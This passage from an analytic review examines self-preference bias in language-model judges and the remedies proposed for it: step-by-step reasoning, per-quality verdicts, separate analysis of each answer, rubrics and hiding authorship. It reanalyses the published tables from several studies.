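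*FairJudge* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward verdicts that stay the same when the question is asked in different ways. This should help with position bias, but a judge that always prefers its own text would also earn the reward. Zhou and colleagues' approach seems easier to adapt. The judge could rewrite the worse answer in its own words, and training would reward it for rejecting the rewritten version. The training set would also need pairs in which the judge's own answer is better, or the judge might learn to reject its own answers, much as the averaged vectors made Llama do.

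## Asking the judge to reason before it decides

Chain-of-thought prompting asks the judge to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It only requires a different prompt, so unlike steering, it can also be used with closed models. Chen and colleagues found that it lowered the harmful rate of every judge they tried it on. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control comparison and got mixed results, with some judges favouring their own wrong answers more when they reasoned.

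### How strong judges behave when they are wrong

Chen and colleagues used the 500 problems in MATH500, a random 1,000 questions from MMLU, and the Python tasks in MBPP+. A program compared each answer with the key, or ran the code against test cases. They calculated the harmful rate against each of the seven rival models separately and took the plain average:

harmful rate = (1/7) × Σ (own wrong answers chosen over rival k's right ones / questions that only rival k got right).

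Across the 11 judges, accuracy in solving problems correlated with accuracy in judging answers, at 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 on MMLU and 0.90 in programming. But the strong judges were the most likely to choose their own answers when those answers were wrong. Qwen2.5-72B had a harmful rate of 86% in mathematics, though it chose its own answer in only 55% of all its comparisons there. On MMLU the figures were 73% and 52%. Llama-3.2-3B, a much weaker model, had harmful rates of only 33% in mathematics and 30% on MMLU. The pattern was weaker in programming, where Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.3-70B both had a harmful rate of 44%.

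The 86% figure depends heavily on counting each rival equally. Qwen2.5-72B's harmful rate was 100% against five of the rivals, 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small. Most of the five are weak models that could rarely solve a problem Qwen2.5-72B had failed, so each 100% rate against them probably comes from a handful of problems. Counting every problem equally would give a lower figure.

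### The effect of reasoning on the harmful rate

Chen and colleagues compared three settings. In the first, the judge gave its verdict as a single token, without reasoning first. In the second, the same judge reasoned step by step about the same pairs before deciding, usually for 100 to 500 tokens. The third used different judges, built on similar base models but trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes long reasoning before it answers. These judges wrote about 400 to 1,500 tokens.

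The table gives the harmful rate in percent for the three settings, in that order.

| Judge | Mathematics | MMLU | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5 / 22.8 / 15.3 | 48.1 / 41.2 / 40.2 | 65.4 / 21.1 / 12.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34.3 / 21.2 / 17.6 | 73.4 / 68.5 / 61.9 | 44.1 / 34.8 / 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9 / 19.3 / 17.0 | 63.6 / 40.4 / 33.1 | 47.7 / 32.7 / 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.5 / 27.0 / 24.0 | 68.4 / 63.3 / 53.1 | 53.6 / 41.5 / 12.9 |
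| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.0 / 56.2 / 34.6 | 76.0 / 57.1 / 55.9 | 50.2 / 30.1 / 5.4 |

Step-by-step reasoning lowered the rate in all 15 cases. Averaged over the five judges, it fell from 50% to 29% in mathematics, from 66% to 54% on MMLU and from 52% to 32% in programming. The reduction varied a lot between judges. Qwen2.5-7B improved by 38 points in mathematics, while Llama-3.3-70B improved by only 5 on MMLU.

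Judges that wrote more before deciding did not reliably improve more. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the least on MMLU, about 108 tokens per verdict, and improved by 23 points. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the most, about 296 tokens, and improved the least.

The third setting had the lowest rates throughout, but it changed more than the amount of reasoning. The judges trained to reason were different models judging their own answers, so they were wrong on different questions from the ordinary judges. Their low rates in programming are encouraging, but longer reasoning may not be the only cause.

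On MMLU, reasoning made almost no difference when the rival was Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest Llama model. Qwen2.5-14B chose its own wrong answer over this rival's right one 98.1% of the time with or without reasoning, and Llama-3.3-70B's rate rose from 94.3% to 97.1% with reasoning. This may be because the prompt told models to guess if they didn't know the answer. A small model that guesses the right letter may explain it badly, and a judge that reads the explanation carefully would still reject it.

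#### Ties and split verdicts

Some of the improvement may come from how the study scored the verdicts. The judges could call a tie, and the formula does not count a tie as harmful. A judge that moved from choosing its own answers to calling ties would therefore lower its harmful rate without getting more verdicts right. Chen and colleagues do not report the judges' accuracy with reasoning, which would show whether this happened.

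Two of the published tables add to the doubt because they can't both describe the same verdicts. In the first, whenever Qwen2.5-14B chose its own mathematics solution over Gemma-2-2B's and only one of the two was correct, its own was the correct one. In the second, whenever its own solution was wrong and Gemma-2-2B's was right, it chose its own. Qwen2.5-14B was probably allowed to call ties in the first case and forced to choose in the second. If the reasoning judges could still call ties when their harmful rates were measured, the comparison makes reasoning look more effective than it is.

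### The retest with the control comparison

Roytburg and colleagues asked the same five ordinary judges to reason step by step and measured how much extra support each judge gave its own losing answers. They did not retest the judges trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

Each cell in the table below gives the figure without reasoning and then with it. Support for other models' wrong answers is the harmful rate minus the surplus.

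| Task | Judge | Support for own wrong answer (%) | Support for others' wrong answers (%) | Surplus (points) | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Llama-3.1-8B | 32.9 / 16.2 | 37.6 / 23.5 | −4.7 / −7.3 | 129 / 198 |
| MATH500 | Llama-3.3-70B | 21.4 / 29.4 | 25.2 / 25.0 | −3.8 / 4.4 | 50 / 176 |
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7 / 46.6 | 40.3 / 27.7 | 9.4 / 18.9 | 29 / 148 |
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-14B | 35.7 / 45.9 | 38.5 / 27.5 | −2.8 / 18.4 | 28 / 122 |
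| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-32B | 49.1 / 46.6 | 36.7 / 38.3 | 12.4 / 8.3 | 24 / 102 |
| MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B | 35.5 / 46.0 | 35.2 / 58.2 | 0.3 / −12.2 | 145 / 887 |
| MMLU | Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4 / 68.2 | 42.1 / 58.5 | 23.3 / 9.7 | 58 / 591 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8 / 48.1 | 42.5 / 52.9 | 10.3 / −4.8 | 111 / 852 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-14B | 60.0 / 69.6 | 47.1 / 59.3 | 12.9 / 10.3 | 70 / 785 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-32B | 67.6 / 69.3 | 50.5 / 59.0 | 17.1 / 10.3 | 66 / 765 |
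| MBPP+ | Llama-3.1-8B | 29.6 / 22.1 | 28.6 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.6 | 107 / 241 |
| MBPP+ | Llama-3.3-70B | 38.7 / 26.8 | 29.7 / 22.7 | 9.0 / 4.1 | 63 / 196 |
| MBPP+ | Qwen2.5-7B | 45.0 / 27.0 | 38.4 / 26.1 | 6.6 / 0.9 | 73 / 235 |
| MBPP+ | Qwen2.5-14B | 25.8 / 37.3 | 18.9 / 34.8 | 6.9 / 2.5 | 72 / 221 |
| MBPP+ | Qwen2.5-32B | 15.3 / 30.1 | 14.8 / 27.8 | 0.5 / 2.3 | 56 / 219 |

In mathematics, reasoning made Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B better at rejecting other models' wrong answers, but not their own. With reasoning, their surpluses were 18.9 and 18.4 points, both highly significant.

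Whether reasoning caused these surpluses is less certain, because the figures without reasoning come from only 29 and 28 problems. The p-values imply that each of those figures has a standard error of a little over 5 points. The rise for Qwen2.5-7B is therefore less than two standard errors and could be chance. The 21-point rise for Qwen2.5-14B is too large to dismiss as chance.

Roytburg and colleagues report that self-preference rose with reasoning on MMLU. The harmful rate did rise for four of the five judges, but the surplus fell for all five. The surplus fell mainly because the judges' support for other models' wrong answers rose from 43% to about 58% on average. The judges treated their own mistakes and other models' mistakes more evenly, but became worse at spotting both.

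Reasoning helped most clearly in programming. The harmful rate and the surplus both fell for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B, as they should if the remedy works. But the two larger Qwen judges supported wrong code more often when they reasoned, regardless of which model wrote it. Only Llama-3.3-70B still had a significant surplus.

All of these comparisons share a problem, which is that the two conditions use different numbers of questions. The runs with reasoning cover between about 1.5 and 12 times as many questions as the runs without it, and Roytburg and colleagues do not explain why. If the larger sets contain harder questions, the judges' poor results on MMLU may have little to do with reasoning. A fair test would use the same questions in both conditions. Roytburg and colleagues conclude cautiously that reasoning may help in some cases, but that the results are inconsistent across models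 and tasks.

#### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ even before the control is applied. With reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B's harmful rate in mathematics was 19.3% for Chen and colleagues and 46.6% for Roytburg and colleagues. Much of this gap could come from how they score split verdicts, in which the judge chooses its own answer in one order and the rival's in the other. Chen and colleagues record a tie, which doesn't count as harmful, while Roytburg and colleagues' averaging gives the judge's own answer about half a vote. For example, if the judge chose itself in both orders in 19 of 100 cases, chose the rival in both orders in 26 and split in 55, the first method would give 19% and the second would give 19 + 27.5 = 46.5%.

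Nobody has published the number of split verdicts, so this is only a guess. If the guess is right, much of the improvement that Chen and colleagues measured came from judges that changed their verdict when the order of the answers changed, not from judges that found the right answer.

### Checking the work or repeating the mistake

Chen and colleagues suggest that reasoning leads a judge to reassess its first understanding and consider the other answer more carefully. This is plausible for mathematics and code, where a judge that reasons first can redo a calculation or trace what a function returns. Reasoning should help less when the judge lacks a fact, since writing more does not supply it. The smaller reduction on MMLU is consistent with this, although MMLU also contains questions that need calculation.

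Reasoning could also entrench a mistake. A judge that solves the problem again may misread it in the same way, reach its old answer, and treat the match as evidence that the answer is correct. This would be a case of shared belief, since the same misreading would lead to both the answer and the vote for it.

That could produce a large surplus in a judge with no preference for its own writing. Suppose the judge repeats its old wrong answer 60% of the time and otherwise finds the right one. It votes for the answer that matches its new solution, or picks at random if neither does. It then chooses its own wrong answer 60% of the time. If a third of the substitutes contain the same mistake, it chooses the substitute 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.6 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 40% of the time. The surplus is 20 points, close to the figures for the two smaller Qwen judges in mathematics.

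Both accounts are conjecture. The obvious test is to check whether the judges' reasoning arrived at their old answers, but neither team reports doing so. Roytburg and colleagues' stricter comparison, restricted to substitutes with the same wrong answer, would also help, but they report it only for the main experiments, not for the reasoning runs.

### Models trained to reason, and reasoning effort

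Newer models often have a built-in thinking mode. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared judges with this mode on and off. Thinking made the judges more consistent for every bias tested when the test introduced features that should not affect the verdict. Consistency rose from about 74% to 83% for verbosity, where the irrelevant feature is length, and from 83–91% to 91–94% for the other biases. The paper did not test self-preference, and higher consistency would not rule it out, because a judge that always prefers its own text would be perfectly consistent.

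*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) reports a less favourable result. It tested seven models for biases known from human psychology, though again not for self-preference, and found that models trained to reason were no less biased than comparable models without that training. Anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number seen earlier, was as strong at the highest level of reasoning as with none, though a small change to the prompt reduced it. The study also found that the thinking budget a user requests is a poor predictor of how much the model thinks, so a test of reasoning effort should record the length of the reasoning as well as the setting.

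Anthropic has tested how reasoning effort affects self-preference. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool in which one model writes test scenarios for another and scores the results. In the self-preference scenarios, the tested model has to choose between options of similar quality, such as abstracts for a research paper, and is told that it wrote one of them. The scoring model, Claude Opus 4.1, rates each response from 1 to 10 for self-preference, and a score of 7 or more counts as biased.

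Claude Sonnet 4 showed less bias when allowed more reasoning, with the largest drop between medium and high effort. It increasingly pointed out the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, rather than choosing more evenly among the options. Declining is reasonable, and useful if another judge is available. But this result doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge fairer when it does give a verdict, and declining would not help in pairwise comparisons where the judge isn't told that it wrote one of the answers.

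Changing the reasoning effort of the model that wrote and scored the scenarios altered the ranking of four Claude models more than changing the examples or conversation length did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every configuration, which agrees with the earlier test in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. In the wider comparison of 16 models, Anthropic reports biased responses in 43% of scenarios for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% to 61% for most GPT models. A Claude model did the scoring with each model's identity available to it, so a preference for models from its own family could have affected that comparison.

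Newer Claude models show little of this bias in a different test, according to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. The test measures whether a model rates a transcript higher when told that Claude wrote it. The increase was under 0.2 points out of 10 for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and larger for Claude Haiku 4.5. The summary does not mention reasoning effort, so the improvement may come from training or general ability.

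## Asking for a verdict on each quality separately

A prompt can tell the judge which qualities to compare. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had judges consider which of two answers was more relevant, more accurate, deeper, more logical and clearer before naming a winner. This reduced measured self-preference by an average of 31.5% across four judges, but most of the improvement came from one of them. The team also measured the bias of 20 judges, nine of which favoured other models' answers over their own.

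### Pairs of equal quality

The 20 models each answered 100 questions from AlpacaEval. Two models outside this group, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10 on the five qualities, in steps of 0.25, and the team averaged the scores. The team treated two answers to the same question as equal if their averages differed by at most 0.25. In such a pair, a judge without self-preference should choose its own answer no more often than the other.

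Each judge compared its own answers with equal answers by other models, seeing every pair in both orders. It also compared pairs of equal answers that two other models had written. In each of those pairs the team designated one answer in advance as the target. The bias is

β = ρ − ρ₀,

where ρ is the share of pairs in which the judge chose its own answer in both orders, and ρ₀ is the share of the other pairs in which it chose the target in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of 1,311 pairs and the target both times in 43.4% of 890 pairs. Its bias is therefore 0.307.

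The quality scores are rough. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by 0.54 points on average when scoring the same answer, about twice the gap that Yang and colleagues allow between "equal" answers. Three human experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality, and their groupings matched the scores on 79.8% of pairs, which is respectable because the team had picked hard cases for this check.

Random errors in the scores should largely cancel out. LongCat's bias ranged only from 0.336 to 0.266 as the allowed gap varied from 0 to 0.75 points. But if GPT-5-Chat and Gemini both undervalue something LongCat does well, that error will not cancel out. LongCat's answers will then be better than their scores indicate, whatever gap is allowed, and LongCat will be right to choose them.

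#### What the baseline corrects

Yang and colleagues say that subtracting ρ₀ removes the judge's general preferences for length or style. The formula does not do this. It counts every pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the target. If the judge chooses the same answer in both orders, the target wins in one of the two counts. If the judge's choice changes with the order, the target wins in neither. So ρ₀ is always half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever it likes in an answer. (The published counts suggest that the team used a sample of these pairs, in which case this holds approximately, provided that it picked the targets at random.)

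If a judge always chooses the longer answer, and its own answer is longer in 90% of pairs, then ρ is 0.9, ρ₀ is 0.5 and the measured bias is 0.4, even though its verdicts depend on length, not authorship. The baseline does correct for position bias, because a judge whose verdict often changes with the order of the answers will have a low ρ and a low ρ₀.

A better baseline for style would be how often the other 19 judges choose LongCat's answer in the same pairs. If they choose it as often as LongCat does, LongCat's answers are popular with judges in general. Żatuchin uses the writer effect for this purpose in his reanalysis, and Ansari and colleagues compare each judge's ranking with the other judges' rankings for the same reason.

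### Judges that disfavour themselves

The bias ranged from 0.307 for LongCat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By the team's tests, eight judges significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly disfavoured them and three showed no significant bias. The last column below shows how often each judge chose the better answer in a separate test of judging ability, in which each judge was given 100 pairs of answers whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points.

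| Judge | Own answer chosen twice (ρ) | Baseline (ρ₀) | Bias (β) | Correct on clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | 0.307 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | 0.226 | 82% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.568 | 0.416 | 0.152 | 81% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.476 | 0.352 | 0.124 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | 0.024 | 82% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 | 0.007 | −0.001 | 51% |
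| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.119 | 0.271 | −0.151 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 | 84% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same verdict in both orders on about 84% of pairs of other models' answers (twice 0.422). If it was equally consistent on pairs that included its own answer, it rejected that answer in both orders about 65% of the time and chose it in both orders 19% of the time. Yang and colleagues suggest that it overcorrects. It may also just penalize something in its own answers that GPT-5-Chat and Gemini don't.

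Both good and poor judges can have a bias near zero. DeepSeek-V3-0324 judged well and had little bias. Llama-3.2-3B also had little bias, but it gave the same verdict in both orders on only about 1.4% of other models' pairs, so it had almost no consistent preferences. The team therefore counts a judge as objective only if it gets at least 80% of the clear pairs right and its bias is within 0.08 of zero. Three of the 20 judges qualified. Six others passed the ability test but had a bias above 0.08. With only 100 clear pairs per judge, a judge that scored 78% may be as good as one that scored 81%.

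The 20 biases average about 0.02, or 0.03 for the 13 judges that passed the ability test. If the judges mostly shared a taste, the average should be close to zero, because models that wrote in the popular style would appear to favour themselves, the others would appear to disfavour themselves, and the two groups would roughly balance. If favouring one's own text were widespread, the average should be well above zero. The published figures aren't enough to determine how much of LongCat's or Claude's result reflects a shared taste, but they give little support to the idea that models generally prefer their own answers when quality is equal.

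The results by type of task are less reliable. For Qwen3-235B-Thinking, the paper reports biases of 0.336 on writing tasks, 0.466 on requests for information and 0.540 on explanations. These tasks make up 86% of the questions, so these figures are very hard to reconcile with an overall bias of 0.124. A second table gives different figures for the same tasks, including 0.86 for writing.

### Five questions in place of one

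Yang and colleagues base this remedy on research suggesting that people who have to weigh many things at once fall back on shortcuts. A judge that recognises its own formatting, for example, might let that one cue decide the whole verdict. In their procedure, the judge picks a winner on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity in turn, and the answer that wins on at least three of the five wins the comparison. They caution that the parallel with human memory is only an analogy.

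Whether a majority vote helps depends on how the bias is spread over the five qualities. Suppose a judge's formatting preference decides the clarity verdict in favor of its own answer, while its other four verdicts are coin tosses. Its own answer then needs to win at least two of the four tosses, which happens 69% of the time. If the same preference would have decided an overall verdict every time, the vote reduces self-choice from 100% to 69%. But if the judge favors its own answer 60% of the time on each quality, and the five verdicts are independent, its own answer wins the majority 68% of the time, so the vote makes the bias worse.

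A majority vote also gives accuracy and clarity equal weight. A wrong answer that is deeper, clearer and better organised can beat a correct one by three votes to two, and a judge that makes the same mistake as the wrong answer will not give the correct one the accuracy vote either.

The prompt printed in the paper does not match the procedure. It lists the five questions with an instruction to consider each one, but the judge must then make a final decision "based on overall quality" and output only a single letter. The judge never writes down its five verdicts, so nobody can count a majority. If the team used this prompt, the experiment tested the effect of reminding the judge of five criteria rather than a vote on them. The example calculations above would then not apply, and recording and counting the verdicts might give better or worse results.

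### The reduction in each judge

Yang and colleagues tested the prompt on the four judges with the highest bias. They also asked the judges for step-by-step reasoning, which had a smaller effect on all four and slightly raised the bias of DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Judge | Original bias | With reasoning | With five qualities | Reduction with five qualities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.307 | 0.211 | 0.092 | 69.9% |
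| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.226 | 0.234 | 0.206 | 8.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.181 | 0.155 | 0.133 | 26.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.152 | 0.123 | 0.120 | 21.1% |

The headline reduction of 31.5% is the unweighted average of the last column, and it describes none of the judges well. LongCat's bias fell to 0.092, whereas a 31.5% cut would have left it at about 0.21. The reductions for the other three judges average 19%. All four judges' biases stayed above the paper's limit of 0.08.

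The paper reports that all four reductions are statistically significant. It estimates the standard error of a single bias figure at about 0.022, which implies a standard error of about 0.031 for the difference between two independent figures. LongCat's reduction of 0.215 is therefore clearly real. The reductions for Gemma-3-12B (0.048), Gemma-3-27B (0.032) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (0.020) are at most about one and a half standard errors, so they could be chance. The true standard errors of these reductions are probably somewhat smaller, because the same pairs were used before and after.

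None of the judges with negative self-preference received the new prompt. If the prompt makes judges more even-handed, it should bring Claude Sonnet 4.5 closer to choosing its own answer half the time. If it only makes judges less inclined to choose their own answers, it would strengthen Claude's bias against its own.

#### Which baseline the reduction starts from

According to the paper's methods section, the original condition scored each answer on its own, from 0 to 10 on five qualities, and the remedy replaces this with a direct comparison. The results do not fit that description, because the four original biases are identical to the figures from the main experiment, where the judge compared two answers and replied with one letter. The methods section also cites that one-letter prompt for details of the supposed single-answer condition.

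The 31.5% reduction therefore comes from comparing two versions of a pairwise prompt, one with the list of qualities and one without it. It is not evidence that comparing answers is fairer than scoring them one at a time. The paper's argument for that claim is that a single cue can inflate all five of an answer's scores.

#### Whether the judges still judged well

Yang and colleagues report that the judges remained about as good at the clear pairs under the new prompt, but they give no numbers for this. The result rules out a collapse in judging ability but shows little about harder cases, because answers that differ by 2.5 points are easy to tell apart. The main test cannot measure a loss of accuracy either, because it pairs answers of equal quality, so neither is the correct choice. One of the four judges, Gemma-3-12B, had also failed the initial ability test, with 78%, and Yang and colleagues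 call the bias figures of such judges practically meaningless.

The measured bias can also fall without any change in which answer the judge prefers. Suppose a judge chooses its own answer in both orders in 60% of pairs, rejects it in both orders in 20%, and gives a verdict that depends on the order in the rest. If it is equally consistent on other models' answers, its bias is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If a longer prompt then makes half of its consistent verdicts depend on the order, its bias falls to 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, although its consistent verdicts still favour its own answer three to one. The paper doesn't give ρ and ρ₀ separately for the new prompt, so this could explain some of the reduction. The clear pairs would not reveal it, because a judge that is consistent when one answer is much better may still be inconsistent when the two are close.

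### Reading each answer alone first

Yang and colleagues separate the qualities but still have the judge compare the two answers side by side. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) argue that this format is part of the problem. They suggest that a judge comparing two answers directly attends to whatever difference is easiest to see, such as length or an authoritative tone, whereas a judge scoring one answer on its own can measure it only against the instruction.

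They compared the two formats on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, where the worse answer looks better, and on ordinary answers from MT-Bench. They also tested a combination of the two formats, PRePair, which works in three steps:

1. The judge reads the instruction and the first answer alone, and writes an analysis of it.
2. It does the same for the second answer.
3. It receives both analyses and chooses the better answer.

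The table gives the percentage of verdicts that agreed with the human label, in the order single scores, direct comparison, PRePair.

| Judge | LLMBar adversarial pairs | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.4 / 36.1 / 54.2 | 51.6 / 60.7 / 61.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.4 / 48.6 / 70.8 | not reported |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 / 68.0 / 78.1 | 61.7 / 67.2 / 64.1 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 / 77.7 / 80.9 | 54.6 / 67.9 / 65.3 |
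| GPT-4o | 87.8 / 85.9 / 86.2 | 52.3 / 69.4 / 69.5 |

On the adversarial pairs, every judge was more accurate when it scored answers one at a time than when it compared them directly. GPT-3.5's direct comparisons were less accurate than random guessing, so the superficial features were misleading it. The gap between the two methods narrows as the judges improve, from 16 points for GPT-3.5 to 2 for GPT-4o, and may be smaller still for current models.

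Direct comparison beat single-answer judging on MT-Bench by 5 to 17 points. Part of that lead probably comes from the scoring method. On MT-Bench, the single-answer judge gave a plain rating on a short scale, which often produces ties, whereas on LLMBar the team computed a finer score from the model's probabilities.

Jeong and colleagues also read 100 explanations from judges that had reasoned about an adversarial pair and then chosen wrongly. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the bad answer and still voted for it. Asking these judges for more reasoning would not necessarily help, because they had already found the flaw but given it too little weight.

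PRePair improved on direct comparison for all six judges on LLMBar, including Claude 3 Haiku, whose accuracy rose from 40.8% to 53.6%. The paper reports an average gain of 24.48%, which is an average of relative changes. The average gain in percentage points is about 11, but it may be smaller because another table in the paper lists Llama-3.1-8B's direct-comparison accuracy as 61.4% instead of 48.6%. On MT-Bench, accuracy fell by at most about 3 points.

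To test whether reading the answers separately mattered, and not just writing the analyses, the team had judges write the same analyses with both answers in view. This lowered GPT-3.5's score on LLMBar from 54.2% with the full method to 37.6%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 70.8% to 61.4%. GPT-4o scored 86.2% either way. PRePair needs two extra runs of the judge for a single pair, but the analyses can be reused, so ranking 20 answers by comparing every pair takes 190 comparisons and only 20 analyses.

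These benchmarks measure how much superficial features influence a judge, not self-preference. Jeong and colleagues expect PRePair to weaken preferences for a particular model's style, and it might well do so where style is the cause. It should help less where the cause is shared belief, since a judge that analyses its own wrong answer in isolation will probably still approve of the conclusion.

### Marking against a list of requirements

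Pombal and colleagues tested self-preference itself in several formats, focusing on rubrics, which are lists of requirements that a judge marks as met or not met. Using open models and the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, they had judges mark one requirement at a time, mark all of them at once, give a single figure for the share met, or compare two answers directly. The judges received the same requirements in every format.

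Self-preference was significantly more severe in direct comparison than in the other formats. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a judge identifies its own answer more easily when it appears next to a rival's. This finding supports Jeong and colleagues' argument and means Yang and colleagues' remedy keeps the format in which self-preference is strongest.

Splitting the judgment into smaller questions brought no such benefit. Rubrics were no better than a single overall score, and marking one requirement at a time produced slightly more self-preference than marking all of them together. Pombal and colleagues guess that a narrow question makes it easier for the judge to explain away a failure in its own answer. The results suggest that dividing a verdict into parts is not enough to make it fair.

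#### The same judge on different tasks

The table gives Pombal and colleagues' self-preference ratios when models judge one requirement at a time. A ratio of 1 means no bias. LiveCodeBench covers programming. HealthBench covers medical conversations and has 48,562 requirements written by people. A program cannot check these medical requirements, so the reference label for each is the majority vote of five models.

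| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.16 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 1.05 | 1.17 | 0.80 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

Both Llama 4 models favoured their own answers in programming and disfavoured them in medicine, and all four results were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which strongly disfavoured itself in Yang and colleagues' test, was 78% more likely to pass its own faulty code than an unrelated model's. A model's self-preference therefore looks more task-dependent than fixed, so a judge that is neutral on one kind of question may not be neutral on another.

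Whether a judge appears to favor itself also depends on the measure. Llama-4-Scout's ratio on HealthBench is well below 1, yet it scored its own answers 2.6 points out of 100 too high relative to its average error across all the models it marked. This can happen because a weaker model fails more requirements, so wrongly passing even a small share of them can add more to its total score. By the same measure, GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points and Gemma-3-4B by almost 11, which is enough to change the order of a close leaderboard.

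To control for difficulty in programming, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges had marked them. GPT-5's ratio was about 14 in the hardest group, 15 in the next and 7 in the third. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the ratio was 6.0 overall but 1.1 in the hardest group, where its self-preference was not distinguishable from zero.

#### Which qualities carry the bias

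Pombal and colleagues used HealthBench to estimate how different kinds of requirement affected a judge's tendency to pass its own answers when they fail a requirement. Self-preference was stronger for requirements about communication and emergency referrals than for those about accuracy. It was comparatively weak for requirements about following instructions, which are easier to check. Negative requirements, which deduct points if the answer has a particular fault, also increased self-preference, though by less than some topics did.

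If the same holds for general questions, self-preference affects Yang and colleagues' five qualities unequally. It probably biases verdicts on accuracy the least and verdicts on clarity, the quality closest to communication, among the most. A judge that reported all five verdicts could give accuracy more weight, and its developers could measure the bias on each quality to see which verdicts to trust.

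## Hiding who wrote what

An author's name can bias a judge only if the judge sees it, so this cause of self-preference is the easiest to remove. Chae and colleagues found that judges scored work higher when told it was their own, whether or not it was. Hiding names helps much less with judges that prefer their own writing even without a label, as several recent models do.

### Judging choices that contain no writing

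To keep writing style out of the test, Chae and colleagues used 200 ready-made story constraints, each a single sentence describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each picked the 20 constraints they judged most useful for writing one story. Each model did this 30 times, and none wrote a story.

The selections still differed by model. A simple classifier compared each selection with the other 299, found the five most similar, and guessed the author from those. It was right 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. It identified all 30 of GPT-5.5's selections but only three of the 30 by Mistral Large 3, which chose almost at random. The paper does not report whether the judges could identify their own selections.

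### The blind test

Each model then scored all 300 selections, one at a time and without labels, from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, how much the constraints depended on one another, and whether the story would be worth telling. The table gives the averages over these four criteria.

| Judge | Own selections | Others' selections | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.88 | 3.79 | +1.09 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.78 | 4.92 | +0.86 |
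| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.86 | 4.34 | +0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.01 | 3.50 | +0.51 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.73 | 4.49 | +0.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.41 | 4.21 | +0.21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.51 | 5.47 | +0.04 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5.94 | 6.02 | −0.08 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3.68 | 4.35 | −0.67 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3.75 | 4.65 | −0.90 |

Five gaps are statistically significant: those of Kimi, GPT-5.5 and Claude in their own favour, and those of Grok and the smaller Qwen model against themselves. But Kimi's selections also scored well with nearly every other judge, so it may simply have chosen well. To separate quality from favouritism, much as Żatuchin did for written text, the team fitted

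score = average + judge effect + selector effect + selection effect + β (only where the judge made the selection).

The judge effect measures the judge's strictness, the selector and selection effects measure quality, and β is the extra score a judge gives its own selections.

Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 barely distinguished between selections. On every criterion, at least 81% of their scores fell on two adjacent numbers. Excluding these two from the ten judges lowered β from +0.181 (95% interval 0.13 to 0.23) to +0.003 (−0.05 to 0.06).

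The exclusion therefore matters a lot. The controls matter less than they seem to, because strictness and quality cancel out of the average when the same ten models serve equally often as judges and as selectors. The plain average of the ten gaps in the table is 0.18, the same as the controlled figure.

For the eight remaining judges, the gaps average 0.23 before the controls. A fall from 0.23 to 0.003 implies that these judges scored the selections by Llama and Mistral roughly a point lower than one another's. Llama and Mistral gave nearly everything the same score, so they did not mark their own selections down in the same way. Leaving them out seems reasonable, because a judge that cannot tell good selections from bad ones is not favouring itself, even if its scores look like favouritism compared with the other judges'.

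#### The check on the exclusion

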